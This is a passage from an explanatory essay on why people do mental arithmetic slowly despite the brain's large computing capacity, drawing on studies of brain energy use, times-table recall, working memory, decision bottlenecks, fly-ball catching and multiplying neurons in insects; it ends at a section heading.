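Sokoloff and his colleagues considered several explanations. Thinking might require no extra energy, or the brain might use its energy more efficiently when it has work to do. Increases in some areas might cancel out decreases in others. The neurons that do the sums might be such a small part of the brain that their extra oxygen use was undetectable, in which case very little of the brain would work on a sum.

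The experiment can't settle the matter, because its participants were not very relaxed during the resting measurements. Another group of young men, measured at rest by the same team with the same method, used only 3.3 cubic centimetres. The researchers suspected that the prospect of doing sums had made their participants anxious from the start. A 5 per cent rise during the arithmetic would have been 0.2 cubic centimetres, less than a third of the difference between the two resting groups, so the study could easily have missed it.

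Later work suggests that the rise is about that size. Researchers can now inject a radioactive form of glucose, the brain's main fuel, and see where it collects. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues review such studies in *The metabolic costs of cognition* (2025) and conclude that effortful thought with a definite goal uses only about 5 per cent more energy than rest. A brain runs on about 17 watts, so the extra is less than one watt. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) gives the example of studying a bus timetable in a new city, and attributes the other 95 per cent to the brain's base load.

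Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka (2025), in *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap*, reach a similar figure from more varied results. The few studies that measured glucose use across the whole brain found changes ranging from no significant difference to a rise of about 10 per cent. They estimate that a task usually takes no more than 5 per cent of the brain's energy, which is about 1 per cent of the body's. They also reject the popular claim that chess players burn 6,000 kilocalories a day at tournaments. In the laboratory, professional players did not use significantly more energy during a match than when sitting at rest.

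Energy use can change more in individual areas than in the brain as a whole. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka put the largest regional increase at about 50 per cent and suggest, as Sokoloff had, that decreases elsewhere may offset it. In many fMRI studies, tasks do reduce the signal in the default mode network, a group of areas that are most active when people let their minds wander.

A fall in the fMRI signal, however, is poor evidence that part of the brain is using less energy. Epp and her colleagues measured oxygen use as well as the ordinary fMRI signal. Where the signal rose during the sums, blood flow was on average 6.5 per cent higher than in the vowel task and oxygen use 3.1 per cent higher. But oxygen use had gone down at about a third of the points with a higher signal, and had gone up at about two-thirds of those with a lower signal. Blazey, Lee and colleagues found something similar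 for glucose in *Task-evoked deactivations* (2026), a study of 22 older adults who pressed a button when a pattern appeared and thought of words that began with three given letters. Glucose use did not fall where the signal fell, and it usually rose. Neither of these tasks was arithmetic, but both this study and Epp's make it less likely that a large drop in energy use in the default mode network is masking a large increase elsewhere.

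### Total and additional computation

A sum may involve more than about 5 per cent of the brain's operations, because neurons that are already active can change what they are working on. The 5 per cent figure covers only the additional computation, which is the amount by which the neurons' activity exceeds its level at rest. The total computation is everything the neurons involved do towards the answer. Treating the two as equal assumes that the other 95 per cent of operations would have happened anyway and have nothing to do with the sum. Similarly, an FM radio transmitter draws the same power whether it is broadcasting speech, music or silence, so its power use doesn't show how much of the day went to news.

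Brains resemble the transmitter in this respect because they are never really at rest. A person who has nothing to do daydreams, remembers and plans. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka point out that most neurons keep firing even when nothing they respond to is present, and cite evidence that this may protect them from toxic by-products building up. When mice go hungry, neurons in their visual cortex fire as often as before and save energy in other ways. An area could therefore switch entirely from daydreaming to multiplication and use hardly any more energy.

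The extra energy also does not grow in proportion to the amount of work. Jamadar and her colleagues describe a study in which energy use changed most when people went from resting to an easy version of a task, and changed little more when the task got harder. If arithmetic behaves the same way, someone who calculates twice as fast will not use twice as much extra energy per second, so the extra energy per digit step depends heavily on the person's speed.

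Extra energy may also go to something other than the sum. Anxiety could raise the brain's energy use, as Sokoloff and his colleagues suspected, and so could learning. If all the extra 5 per cent went into signals between neurons, the number of signals could rise by about 7 per cent, because signalling takes only about 70 per cent of the energy that grey matter uses. The rest keeps the cells alive and ready to fire.

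Total computation is the better measure for the gap. The usual estimates count all synaptic events, including those that would go on at rest, and an event that helps to produce the answer belongs to the sum even if the same synapse would otherwise have been busy with a daydream. The additional computation is still useful as a deliberately harsh correction. If a share f of the brain's operations goes into the sum, then at Sanz's speed of 7.8 digit steps per second

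operations per digit step = f × 10^15 / 7.8.

| What counts as work on the sum | Share of the brain's operations | Operations per digit step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the brain does | 100% | 1.3 × 10^14 |
| Half the brain | 50% | 6.4 × 10^13 |
| Additional activity, if it matches the extra energy | 5% | 6.4 × 10^12 |
| The clusters for addition | 2.2% | 2.8 × 10^12 |
| The clusters for multiplication | 1.3% | 1.7 × 10^12 |
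| A hundredth of the brain | 1% | 1.3 × 10^12 |
| Only the additional activity in the multiplication clusters | 0.04% | 5 × 10^10 |

The last row applies the 3.1 per cent increase in oxygen use that Epp and her colleagues found in areas where the signal rose, and only to the small volume on which many studies agree. The result, 50 billion operations per digit step, is almost certainly too low, since it leaves out the wider areas that took part and any activity that switched to the sum without increasing. The more reasonable corrections leave a trillion or more.

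All these figures depend on the assumption that operations are spread evenly through the brain's volume or in proportion to its energy use, and no scanner can check that. The ordinary fMRI scans in Epp's study recorded an image of the brain every 1.2 seconds, long enough for Sanz to complete nine digit steps. Each point in the image was a cube three millimetres across, which in the cortex contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. A change in the signal from one cube can't show how many of its neurons were working on the sum or what each one computed.

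The share of the brain's neurons working on a sum could be much smaller than the active areas suggest. Jamadar and her colleagues note that the brain often saves energy through sparse coding, in which only a small proportion of the neurons in a group carry the information at any moment. If one neuron in a thousand within the multiplication clusters contributed to Sanz's product, and those neurons were otherwise typical, each digit step would take about 1.7 billion operations. That would account for nearly five of the fourteen powers of ten in the gap. The other nine would have to come from how those neurons do the sum.

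## Why each step takes so long

Sanz spent about 0.13 seconds on each digit step, and an ordinary adult spends a second or more. Psychologists study these steps by measuring how long people take to do sums, which mistakes they make and what else they can do at the same time, because they cannot observe every neuron at work.

### 47 × 86 in the head

An adult who multiplies 47 by 86 mentally will probably split both numbers into tens and units. One convenient order starts with the largest parts:

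- 40 × 80 = 3,200
- 40 × 6 = 240, making 3,440
- 7 × 80 = 560, making 4,000
- 7 × 6 = 42, making 4,042

Multiplying 47 by 86 in the head, working from the left, takes four products from the times table and three additions. The second addition, 3,440 + 560, is the hardest because it involves two carries. The person also has to remember the running total and which parts are still to be multiplied. The usual paper method, which starts from the right, is harder to do mentally. It adds carries within the products, and the person has to remember 47 × 6 = 282 while working out 47 × 80 = 3,760.

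A phone game provides good figures for the four products. Zimmerman, Shalom and colleagues (2016), in *Arithmetic on Your Phone*, report on an app they named Moravec, after the roboticist. In two weeks 513 people, most of them in Argentina, solved more than 90,000 problems on it. When the two factors were different single digits with a product P, the average player took

2,406 + 35.0 × P milliseconds

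and gave a wrong answer 1.56 + 0.211 × P per cent of the time.

| Product needed for 47 × 86 | Expected time on the app | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 8 = 32 | 3.5 s | 8.3% |
| 4 × 6 = 24 | 3.2 s | 6.6% |
| 7 × 8 = 56 | 4.4 s | 13.4% |
| 7 × 6 = 42 | 3.9 s | 10.4% |

These times include reading the problem, typing the answer and pressing enter, so they are much longer than recall itself. *Arithmetic in two languages* avoided the typing by having bilingual adults judge whether a product on the screen was correct. Their average times were 0.89 seconds for small problems and 1.17 seconds for large ones, which still include reading and responding.

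The errors matter more, because if one multiplication in ten is wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all four products right is about 66 per cent. About a third of attempts would fail before the person added anything. A processor with that error rate would be useless, although some of the app's errors must be slips of the thumb, and an adult at a desk would do better.

### Searching the times table

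People find 7 × 8 harder than 2 × 3, though a processor takes the same time over both. Psychologists call this difficulty with larger products the problem-size effect. *The neural bases of the multiplication problem-size effect across countries* gives two reasons why large products might be harder to recall. Children practise them less at school, and these problems tend to bring several candidate answers to mind. For example, 8 × 6 may evoke 56 as well as 48.

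The mistakes people make fit this explanation. On the app, 43 per cent of wrong answers were correct for a neighbouring problem in the times table, such as 42 or 54 for 6 × 8. Near misses like 47 or 49 were less common. This pattern does not prove that players recalled the answers, because someone who adds up sixes and loses count will also land on 42 or 54. Zimmerman and colleagues suspect some repeated addition. Players answered problems with the larger number first, such as 7 × 4, about 45 milliseconds faster than the reverse, perhaps because adding up four sevens takes fewer steps than seven fours. But the difference is small, so players probably recalled most answers whole.

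A model of recall published in 2005 predicts that a product is easier to remember if it shares its tens or units digit with its neighbours in the multiplication table. The neighbours of 42 (7 × 6) are 35, 36, 48 and 49, two of which also begin with 4. The neighbours of 56 (7 × 8) are 48, 49, 63 and 64, none of which begins with 5 or ends with 6. Of the four products needed to work out 47 × 86, only 56 has no neighbour with a matching tens or units digit.

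The competition may extend well beyond neighbours. Sapir-Yogev and Ashkenazi (2025), in *Automatic activation of the shared-digit network*, cite their earlier finding that a single-digit multiplication automatically activates all others that share a digit with it. For 7 × 8 that makes 14 rivals, if both factors run from 2 to 9. The brain evidently does a lot of work in parallel within a single step, and spends part of the time settling on one answer. This explains the delay and the errors better than it explains the number of operations, since a computer could compare 7 × 8 with every entry in the times table using a few hundred operations.

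Other differences in speed depend on what people have learned rather than how much they have to calculate. By the app's formulas, 7 × 7 takes about 2.7 seconds, while multiplying two different numbers with a similar product takes 4.1 seconds. Players answered problems with a 5 in them about a third of a second faster than expected from the size of the product. They were also quicker with products that rhyme in Spanish, such as *seis por cuatro es veinticuatro*.

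The rhymes fit the triple-code model, in which people remember the times table as words. *Representation of Multiplication Facts* describes a test in which people judged whether the middle one of three numbers was exactly halfway between the others. They were faster when all three belonged to the same times table, as 21, 24 and 27 do. Talking at the same time slowed them down more on these sets than on others, but they were still faster on them. The brain therefore seems to store products as speech, though probably not only as speech.

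### Holding the partial results

The software newsletter Computer Things describes a common experience of multiplying 14 × 87 mentally. The writer finds each product easy but can't keep the results of four multiplications and three additions in mind. The writer repeats 28 + 320 three or four times, then loses track and has to start again.

Psychologists usually explain such failures with a model of working memory that Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed in 1974. In this model, a phonological loop holds words and sounds by repeating them silently, a visuospatial sketchpad holds images and positions, and a central executive directs attention and updates what the other two contain. Researchers test the model by having people calculate while a second task occupies one of the components. According to *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, mental arithmetic depends mainly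 on the executive and the loop, and carrying adds to the load on both.

Updating what is in memory seems to be harder than storing it. Han, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Memory Updating and Mental Arithmetic*, gave adults, mostly students in Taiwan, 80 multiplications to do mentally, from 35 × 4 to problems like 35 × 67. The same people did three memory tasks. In one, digits appeared in three to five boxes, followed by instructions such as "+1" or "−4", and participants had 1.3 seconds to change the remembered digit each time. In another, they remembered letters while judging sentences, and in the third, they remembered the positions of dots.

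Only scores on the updating task predicted how accurately the 47 people in the analysis multiplied. The correlation was 0.62, compared with 0.18 for the letter task and 0.19 for the dot task. Since the updating task includes small sums, people might have done well at both because they were good at arithmetic. Han's team therefore ran a second experiment with other updating tasks. Scores on a task that used positions and no numbers also predicted performance, but only on the harder multiplications. Scores on tasks that involved updating verbal or numerical information without calculating did not predict performance. So skill at multiplication is partly linked to a general ability to update what one remembers, but the evidence is mixed.

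*The Roles of the Central Executive and Visuospatial Storage in Mental Arithmetic* also concludes that monitoring and updating a sequence mattered much more for addition than keeping an image in mind. Someone who works out 9 + 4 by counting, for example, has to increase the total from 9 to 13 while keeping track of how many steps they have counted.

Working memory limits the length of the sums people can do, but it can't be the main limit on their speed. A person with pencil and paper doesn't have to remember partial results, yet completes only 0.6 or 0.7 digit steps per second. Writing takes some of that time, but hardly enough to explain such a slow rate.

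### Multiplying with photographs

In the 2011 blog post *Force multiplier*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how his doctoral student Andrew Drucker multiplied 9,883,603,368 by 4,288,997,768 in his head. Drucker had no special training in mental arithmetic and was not allowed to write. He greatly expanded his memory by using a collection of photographs from the website Flickr, which he could not rearrange or mark.

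The method relies on people's excellent memory for whether they have seen a picture before. To store a digit, the person calculating needs ten unfamiliar photographs, one for each possible value, and studies the one that stands for the right value. To read the digit back, they look through the set for the photograph that seems familiar. Looking at the others makes them familiar too, so a digit that will be needed again may have to go into a fresh set. Extra photographs provide a backup in case one isn't memorable enough. The multiplication follows the ordinary school method, which Drucker chose because it needs a lot of memory.

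He got the right answer, 42,390,752,785,149,282,624, after seven hours. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes 100 single-digit multiplications and 99 additions, so he averaged about two minutes per step, a thousand times slower than Sanz. He must have spent most of that time storing and finding digits.

Drucker said in the discussion under Aaronson's post that he would probably have failed at 15 digits without more practice, because he would have looked at the wrong photograph or forgotten where he was in the procedure. He didn't see his memory for the pictures as the obstacle. He could have stored his place in photographs too, but that would have taken even more time. A better memory let an untrained person do a sum that would otherwise have been far beyond him, but he still had to do every read, write and decision in turn. The experiment can't show how fast someone with an equally large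 but instant memory would be. People are also slow when they calculate on paper, which is the closest thing to such a memory.

### One decision at a time

When two signals follow each other closely and each calls for a different response, people respond late to the second. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. Sigman and Dehaene (2005), in *Parsing a Cognitive Task*, used it to find out which part of a task delays the next one. Their participants compared numbers and identified tones. The researchers varied how the numbers were written, how far apart they were in value, how complicated the response was and how much time separated the two tasks.

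One model of doing two tasks at once divides each task into perceiving, deciding and responding. The tasks can overlap in perceiving and responding, but the second decision has to wait for the first. Making the first decision harder therefore delays both responses. A more complicated movement in the first task doesn't delay the second, because the person can already be deciding about a tone in the second task while pressing a button for the first. Experimental results supported a bottleneck in the deciding stage.

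In *The Brain's Router* (2010), Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues put the time per step at 100 to 500 milliseconds when people chain mental operations in a new order. That is two to ten steps per second, a range that includes Sanz's 7.8. They also simulated spiking neurons to show how the bottleneck could arise. In the simulation, sensory neurons feed a "router", a group of neurons that connects a stimulus to whichever response the current task requires. Router neurons add up the incoming evidence until their activity reaches a threshold, which triggers the response.

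When the second stimulus arrived 100 milliseconds after the first, the simulated sensory neurons responded to it almost as if there had been no first stimulus. But the router neurons for the second stimulus had to wait, because the neurons that set up the first task were inhibiting the ones that set up the second. The result of the sensory processing stayed in a memory buffer until the first response was over. The simulation reproduced the delays seen in people, but its designers had built in the inhibition and a single router. It therefore shows how a brain could be limited to one decision at a time, but doesn't explain why a brain wouldn't have many routers.

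### A serial machine built from parallel parts

The same group extended the idea to longer calculations in *The human Turing machine* (Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues, 2011). The paper proposes that each mental step involves a massive parallel computation, whose result feeds a slow system that selects one operation at a time. The title refers to Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an abstract computer modelled on a person calculating with paper. According to Dehaene's lecture slides for the Collège de France (2006), Turing assumed that this person is aware of only one mental object at a time, performs a small set of elementary operations without awareness, and does everything else as a series of those operations.

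The brain may break a calculation into steps to control errors. *A neuronal device for the control of multi-step computations* (Zylberberg, Paz and colleagues, 2013) starts from a warning by the mathematician John von Neumann that later parts of a long calculation amplify errors made early on. Digital computers avoid this by rounding every signal to 0 or 1. The paper suggests that the brain gathers noisy evidence for a while and then commits to one result, so the next step starts from a single value, such as 56, instead of a range of nearby values. On this account, each step is slow because the brain needs time to gather enough evidence for a reliable result.

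The network's design also suggests why a person can't recall 7 × 6 and 7 × 8 at the same time. One set of number neurons represents all values, with a group for each number. To read out a value, the groups inhibit each other until only one is active. A separate group of neurons, called a pointer, stores the value by briefly strengthening its connections with the right number group. These connections fade within a few hundred milliseconds. Since all the pointers share the same number neurons, the network can read only one pointer at a time.

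The researchers tested the design by making it count. The counter stores a current number and a final number, compares them, advances the current number by one if they differ, and repeats. The researchers set every connection by hand and left open how a brain could learn such a program, so the counter shows only that neurons could do arithmetic this way.

On this account, a person doing sums is rather like a fast computer simulating an old pocket calculator. Someone pressing the simulated buttons gets answers at the calculator's pace, however fast the computer is, because the computer's speed goes into producing the simulation. So 10^15 operations per second and eight digit steps per second could both be correct figures for the same brain.

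The serial-machine account explains the size of the gap less well. If a simulation spends 100 instructions on each instruction of the machine it imitates, seven nested simulations would be needed to account for a factor of 10^14. The account also assumes that the fast underlying machine could multiply if someone wrote the right program for it. A computer has circuits for multiplication, but the account doesn't include any in the brain.

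### Ten bits per second

The limit on deliberate thought is not specific to arithmetic. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected nearly a century of measurements and concluded that people do most things at around 10 bits per second. Their first example is a typist copying 120 words a minute:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

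A character of English carries only about one bit of information because a reader can often guess the next letter. Typists rely on this predictability and type random letters far more slowly.

People's fingers don't seem to limit their speed. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors inspect a Rubik's cube and then solve it without seeing it. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits of information. A record holder inspected a cube in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Competitors typically spend about as long inspecting the cube as turning it. If their hands were much slower than their minds, the turning would take longer than the inspection.

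| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Choosing a response to one of several lights | 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest level | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

The figures vary by a factor of ten, so "10 bits" is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. That variation is small compared with the gap between this rate and that of the senses. Each of the six million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, for a total of 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister round this to a billion and divide it by 10 to get a ratio of 10^8, which they think may be the largest unexplained number in brain science. Even a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second, the same rate as the whole person.

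This ratio compares information coming in with information going out. It differs from the gap because it doesn't measure the computation in between. A chess player typically has about 30 legal moves, so choosing one conveys roughly five bits, whether the player thought for a second or half an hour. Meister told the journalist Carl Zimmer (2024) that the result was a counterweight to hyperbole about how complex and powerful the brain is. A low output rate alone doesn't show that such claims are exaggerated, since it leaves out intermediate results such as Sanz's running totals.

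Several replies make a related point about the body. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has an interest in the matter, calculated that describing a person's posture would take 465 bits per second, based on 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each, read ten times per second. The arithmetic is correct, but it treats every reading as unpredictable, even though an elbow usually moves little in a tenth of a second.

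*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* defends the low figure of 10 bits per second as a measure of decisions alone. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides which face to turn only a few times per second, while the hands, spinal cord and practised habits handle the grip and the corrections. The article adds that these measurements can't rule out a faster stream of plans inside the head. Counting only decisions is appropriate for mental arithmetic, because skill at standing upright doesn't help with 7 × 8. But much of the brain's computing could be useful work that the 10 bits leave out.

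### Why not many sums at once

Zheng and Meister ask the harder question of why deliberate thought needs so many neurons. They reject the idea that neurons are too noisy to work alone. In one experiment, a single neuron in a monkey's cortex distinguished two images as precisely as the whole animal did. They also see little sign that the brain keeps spare copies of its neurons, since a small stroke in the visual cortex can blind a person to part of the scene. Their argument counts against explaining the gap by large-scale averaging. It doesn't rule out the idea that steps help control errors, because even precise neurons can make small errors that grow over a long chain.

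Nor does each decision seem to need much machinery. Zheng and Meister cite a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons that makes simple choices much as monkeys do. An average neuron's share of 10^15 operations per second is about 12,000, so such a circuit would perform about 3 million operations in the 0.13 seconds of one digit step. A human brain has enough neurons for 43 million of these circuits. Multiplying the two figures gives the whole gap:

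3 × 10^6 × 4.3 × 10^7 ≈ 1.3 × 10^14.

On these assumptions, about half of the fourteen powers of ten in the gap come from making a decision with neurons instead of logic gates, and half from making only one decision at a time. This split depends on the size of the circuit, and recalling a product probably involves more than choosing between two options. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network that Zheng and Meister also mention, had 650,000 artificial neurons. A circuit of that size would use a billion operations per step, and the brain would have room for about 130,000 such circuits.

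Nobody knows why the brain can't run even a few such circuits side by side on different sums. Meister told Scientific American that if people could have 1,000 thoughts at once, the discrepancy would be much smaller. He and Zheng discuss a proposal that brains evolved to steer an animal, which can only be in one place and make one movement at a time. Human thought may have taken over this machinery and kept the restriction. They admit that this doesn't identify the circuit responsible, and say that no convincing candidate exists. They also speculate that many neurons direct information between the thousands of brief tasks in an ordinary day. Making tea, for instance, involves 45. If so, much of the brain's capacity supports switching between tasks and can't be devoted to a single one.

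### What practice changes

Practice helps most people quite quickly. Six users of the Moravec app solved more than 2,000 problems each, playing for many hours a day, and after two weeks could square three-digit numbers in less than a minute. These six were the keenest of 513 volunteers, so others might not improve as much. They had also learned a method that replaces a hard square with an easier product:

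x² = (x − a) × (x + a) + a².

For 983², a good choice of a is 17. The first part is then 966 × 1,000 = 966,000, and adding 17² = 289 gives 966,289. Direct multiplication would take nine single-digit multiplications. During a talk, an audience member asked the Edinburgh mathematician Alexander Aitken to square seven numbers, including 983. According to Hunter (1962), who studied Aitken's methods, every answer was correct.

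Experts also store numbers differently. World Mental Calculation's *Working Memory* advises calculators to picture digits instead of repeating them silently, because replaying sounds takes time and people can confuse a remembered sound with a similar one without noticing. This advice comes from practitioners, not an experiment, but abacus training applies the same idea. Each column of a Japanese abacus has one bead worth five and four worth one, so 7 is shown with the five and two of the ones. Users who picture the beads can see an entire number as a pattern and add to several columns at once.

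The records suggest that much of the gain comes from this. A person with a pencil takes 1.4 seconds per digit when adding. The flash anzan class took 0.05 seconds per digit, which seems too fast if a mental step requires 100 to 500 milliseconds. But if a practised student adds a three-digit number as a single pattern, each step takes 0.14 seconds, which is within that range. The students' thirtyfold advantage over the person with a pencil then comes from steps that are ten times faster and cover three times as many digits. Their advantage over an ordinary adult working without paper might approach a hundredfold.

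Steps can't become much faster than that, because the brain needs time to gather evidence and settle on a result. The calculator can take larger steps by memorising more products, but the number of products grows extremely fast. The table below shows what it would take to multiply eight-digit numbers in larger blocks, if a person could memorise at 10 bits per second without stopping or forgetting anything.

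| Digits per block | Steps for an eight-digit product | Products to know | Time to memorise them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 100 | about a minute |
| 2 | 31 | 10,000 | 4 hours |
| 4 | 7 | 10^8 | 8 years |
| 8 | 1 | 10^16 | 1.7 billion years |

Children need years to learn the first row, so the real times are far longer. The last row, the table of eight-digit products, would also not fit in a brain. Zheng and Meister estimate that a brain's synapses could store at most 5 × 10^14 bits, about a thousandth of what the table would need. Even von Neumann, who could reportedly multiply two eight-digit numbers in his head with little effort, must therefore have built the answer from smaller pieces. MacTutor's *Memory, mental arithmetic and mathematics* attributes his ability partly to his nearly perfect memory.

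Using more of the brain would help only if the extra neurons could work on different steps at the same time. In principle, the brain could find all 64 digit products in one of Sanz's problems at once. Adding them in pairs would take six more rounds, so the whole multiplication would need seven rounds instead of 127 steps, making it about 18 times faster. In the competition, Sanz did ten multiplications one after another. To become a billion times faster, he would also have to do more than 50 million at once.

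## Whether the brain calculates quickly outside awareness

The limit of a few steps per second applies to deliberate thought. A popular argument holds that the brain also does mathematics outside awareness, and does it very quickly. A basketball player can glance at a hoop several metres away and throw a ball through it. Working out that throw on paper would require equations for the ball's flight and for every joint in the arm, so, the argument goes, the player's brain must have solved those equations almost instantly. By this reasoning, people are excellent at mathematics but only call it mathematics when they find it hard. The gap between mental arithmetic and estimates of the brain's computing power would then come from testing people on the one kind of calculation they do slowly.

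### Catching a fly ball

Researchers have studied a similar feat in baseball outfielders, who have to run to where a high ball will come down. A physicist could predict the landing point from the ball's speed, its launch angle and gravity, but a fielder may not need to. *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* describes a rule that comes from an analysis by Chapman. Imagine a vertical screen one metre in front of the fielder's eye, with the image of the ball climbing up it. If air resistance is ignored, a ball that stays above eye level for T seconds is ½gt(T − t) metres high after t seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If it is heading straight for the fielder at a horizontal speed v, it is still v(T − t) metres away. The height of the image is the ball's height divided by its distance:

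h = gt / 2v.

The image therefore climbs at a steady speed when the ball is going to reach the fielder. The table shows what a fielder who stands still would see if the ball started 40 metres away and stayed in the air for 3.5 seconds.

| Where the ball will land | Image height after 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m in front of the fielder | 0.42 m | 0.78 m | 0.89 m |
| On the fielder | 0.43 m | 0.86 m | 1.29 m |
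| 3 m behind the fielder | 0.44 m | 0.95 m | 2.34 m |

A fielder should run forward if the ball's image slows down and back if it speeds up. A fielder who keeps the image climbing steadily arrives in time for the catch without knowing g, v or T. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* describes another rule, running sideways so that the ball appears to travel in a straight line. Neither rule involves predicting where the ball will be.

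Fielders probably do more than follow these rules, though. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) call Chapman's rule the dominant account of how people run to a ball coming straight at them, but conclude in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* that people don't use it to judge whether they can reach the ball. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball* describes an opposing view, that good fielders look at the ball, predict where it will land, run there as fast as they can and wait.

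A virtual-reality experiment suggests that fielders do some prediction. In *The predictive outfielder*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) had people in headsets run to intercept a simulated football. In some trials they made gravity 10 per cent stronger or weaker than on Earth, and the 11 people in the analysis changed their paths in response. A simulated fielder that followed an extended form of Chapman's rule did not change its path in the same way, even with extra adjustable parameters. A model that kept predicting the landing point and the time remaining matched people's paths much better. It worked best when its value for gravity was a weighted average of about one-fifth Earth's gravity and four-fifths the simulated gravity. Under normal gravity, the two models produce almost the same paths, so earlier experiments were unlikely to distinguish them.

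Even if fielders do make such predictions, the equations are short. The model estimates the time remaining as

2 × s × γ̇ / (g × θ × cos γ),

where s is the ball's diameter, γ is its angle above eye level, γ̇ is the speed at which that angle is growing, and θ is the angle that the ball takes up in the fielder's view. Two more formulas give the landing point. Together they take about 20 additions, multiplications and divisions, plus a sine and a cosine, and the simulation updated its movements 20 times a second. That comes to less than a thousand operations per second. Finding the ball in the image and controlling the legs surely takes far more computing, as Moravec would expect of skills that animals have needed for so long. But the mathematics in the argument, the equations of the ball's flight, takes about a trillionth of the working value for the brain.

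The participants' predictions were not very exact either. The ball vanished after 90 per cent of its flight, and people pressed a button when they thought it had come back down to eye level. They were about 50 milliseconds late on average, or 14 per cent of the time remaining when the ball vanished. They had no feedback, so they might improve with practice. A 14 per cent error in 47 × 86 would put the answer off by 566.

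### Neurons that multiply

There is more direct evidence that nerve cells can multiply. The best-known example is a large neuron in the locust's visual system, the lobula giant movement detector. It fires strongly when an object approaches on a collision course, and probably helps trigger the escape jump. For *Computation of Object Approach by a Wide-Field, Motion-Sensitive Neuron* (1999), Gabbiani, Krapp and Laurent showed locusts dark squares that seemed to approach at 2 to 10 metres per second. The cell's firing rate rose, peaked and usually fell again before the moment of collision. In each animal, the peak came a fixed time after the square had grown to fill a certain angle of the locust's view, whatever the square's size or speed.

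Multiplying two signals would produce this result. Some inputs excite the cell more when the edges of the object spread faster, and others inhibit it more when the object looks larger. The firing rate followed the product

edge speed × e^(−αθ),

where θ is the object's angular size and α is a constant that differs between animals. For a square of half-width l approaching at speed v, the edge speed is (v/l) × sin²(θ/2). Changing the square's size or speed therefore scales the whole product up or down without moving its peak, which always falls where tan(θ/2) = 1/α. An animal with an α of 3.7, for example, has its peak at 30 degrees.

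Inputs to a neuron mostly add up or cancel out, so it is not obvious how one could multiply. Gabbiani, Krapp and colleagues (2002), in *Multiplicative computation in a visual neuron sensitive to looming*, suggest that the locust's cell works like a slide rule, which multiplies numbers by adding their logarithms. The cell's voltage would reflect the logarithm of the excitation minus that of the inhibition. The cell then turns this voltage into impulses, at a rate that rises nearly exponentially with the voltage, which undoes the logarithms:

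a × 1/b = e^(log a − log b).

The researchers also tested whether the inhibition acts on the cell itself or on its inputs before they reach it. A slowly moving background, which mainly triggers inhibition of the inputs, reduced firing early in the approach but barely affected the peak. When they injected a drug that blocks inhibition on the cell itself, the peak was higher and came later. They concluded that the multiplication probably happens inside the neuron.

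The same responses could instead arise in the network that feeds the cell, according to *Non-Linear Neuronal Responses as an Emergent Property of Afferent Networks*. Keil (2015), in *Dendritic Pooling of Noisy Threshold Processes*, reproduced many of them with a model that pools a large number of noisy channels, each with its own threshold. The noise in the inhibitory channels is essential to the result. The cell's output resembles a product on all these accounts, but computing it may take a whole circuit.

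The computation is fast but imprecise. The peak comes 15 to 35 milliseconds after the object reaches the critical angle, including the time signals take to travel from the eye, whereas Sanz needs about 130 milliseconds for each digit step. The critical angle is between 15 and 40 degrees, depending on the animal, and the cell's error in detecting it is between 3.1 and 11.9 degrees. The error is therefore at least about 8 per cent of the critical angle.

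Fruit flies seem to multiply in a different way. A single light receptor can't detect which way an edge is moving, so a later cell has to compare signals from neighbouring points. In a classic model of motion vision, that cell delays one signal and multiplies it by the other. *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron* (Groschner, Malis and colleagues, 2022) reports recordings in living flies from T4 cells, which do this for bright edges.

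Ohm's law (voltage equals current times resistance) helps explain the mechanism they found. In the dark, one type of input neuron keeps releasing a chemical that holds channels in the T4 cell's membrane open, so current leaks out. When a bright edge arrives from the right direction, this neuron stops releasing the chemical and the channels close. The cell's resistance rises to about 147 per cent of its starting value, just as other inputs supply current. A current of 2 picoamperes through 5.3 gigaohms, roughly the cell's resistance in the dark, changes the voltage by 10.6 millivolts. After the rise in resistance, the same current changes it by 15.6 millivolts.

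A 2019 review, *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion*, had listed the mechanism as an open question and cited electrical recordings that showed no such amplification. Groschner's team measured the rise in resistance directly. When they suppressed the gene for the channels, T4 cells became less selective for direction. At 60 degrees from the preferred direction, the cells' response was still 90 per cent of its maximum, compared with 73 per cent in normal flies. Flies with the suppressed gene also did no better than chance at keeping a dark bar in front of them as they walked on a treadmill.

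An edge moving in the preferred direction changed the cells' voltage by 18.1 millivolts on average, and the reported uncertainty in this average implies a spread of about 30 per cent from cell to cell. The fly evidently copes with this variation, perhaps because it has many such cells.

Multiplication of this kind may be common in larger brains too. Gabbiani, Krapp and colleagues list several likely cases in *Multiplication and stimulus invariance in a looming-sensitive neuron* (2004). In the parietal cortex of monkeys, for example, the direction of gaze scales neurons' responses to what the animal sees. Nobody has fully explained how cells produce these effects. A person's brain could be multiplying a vast number of signals at any moment without the person's awareness, so the basketball argument may be partly right.

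### Why this does not help with 47 × 86

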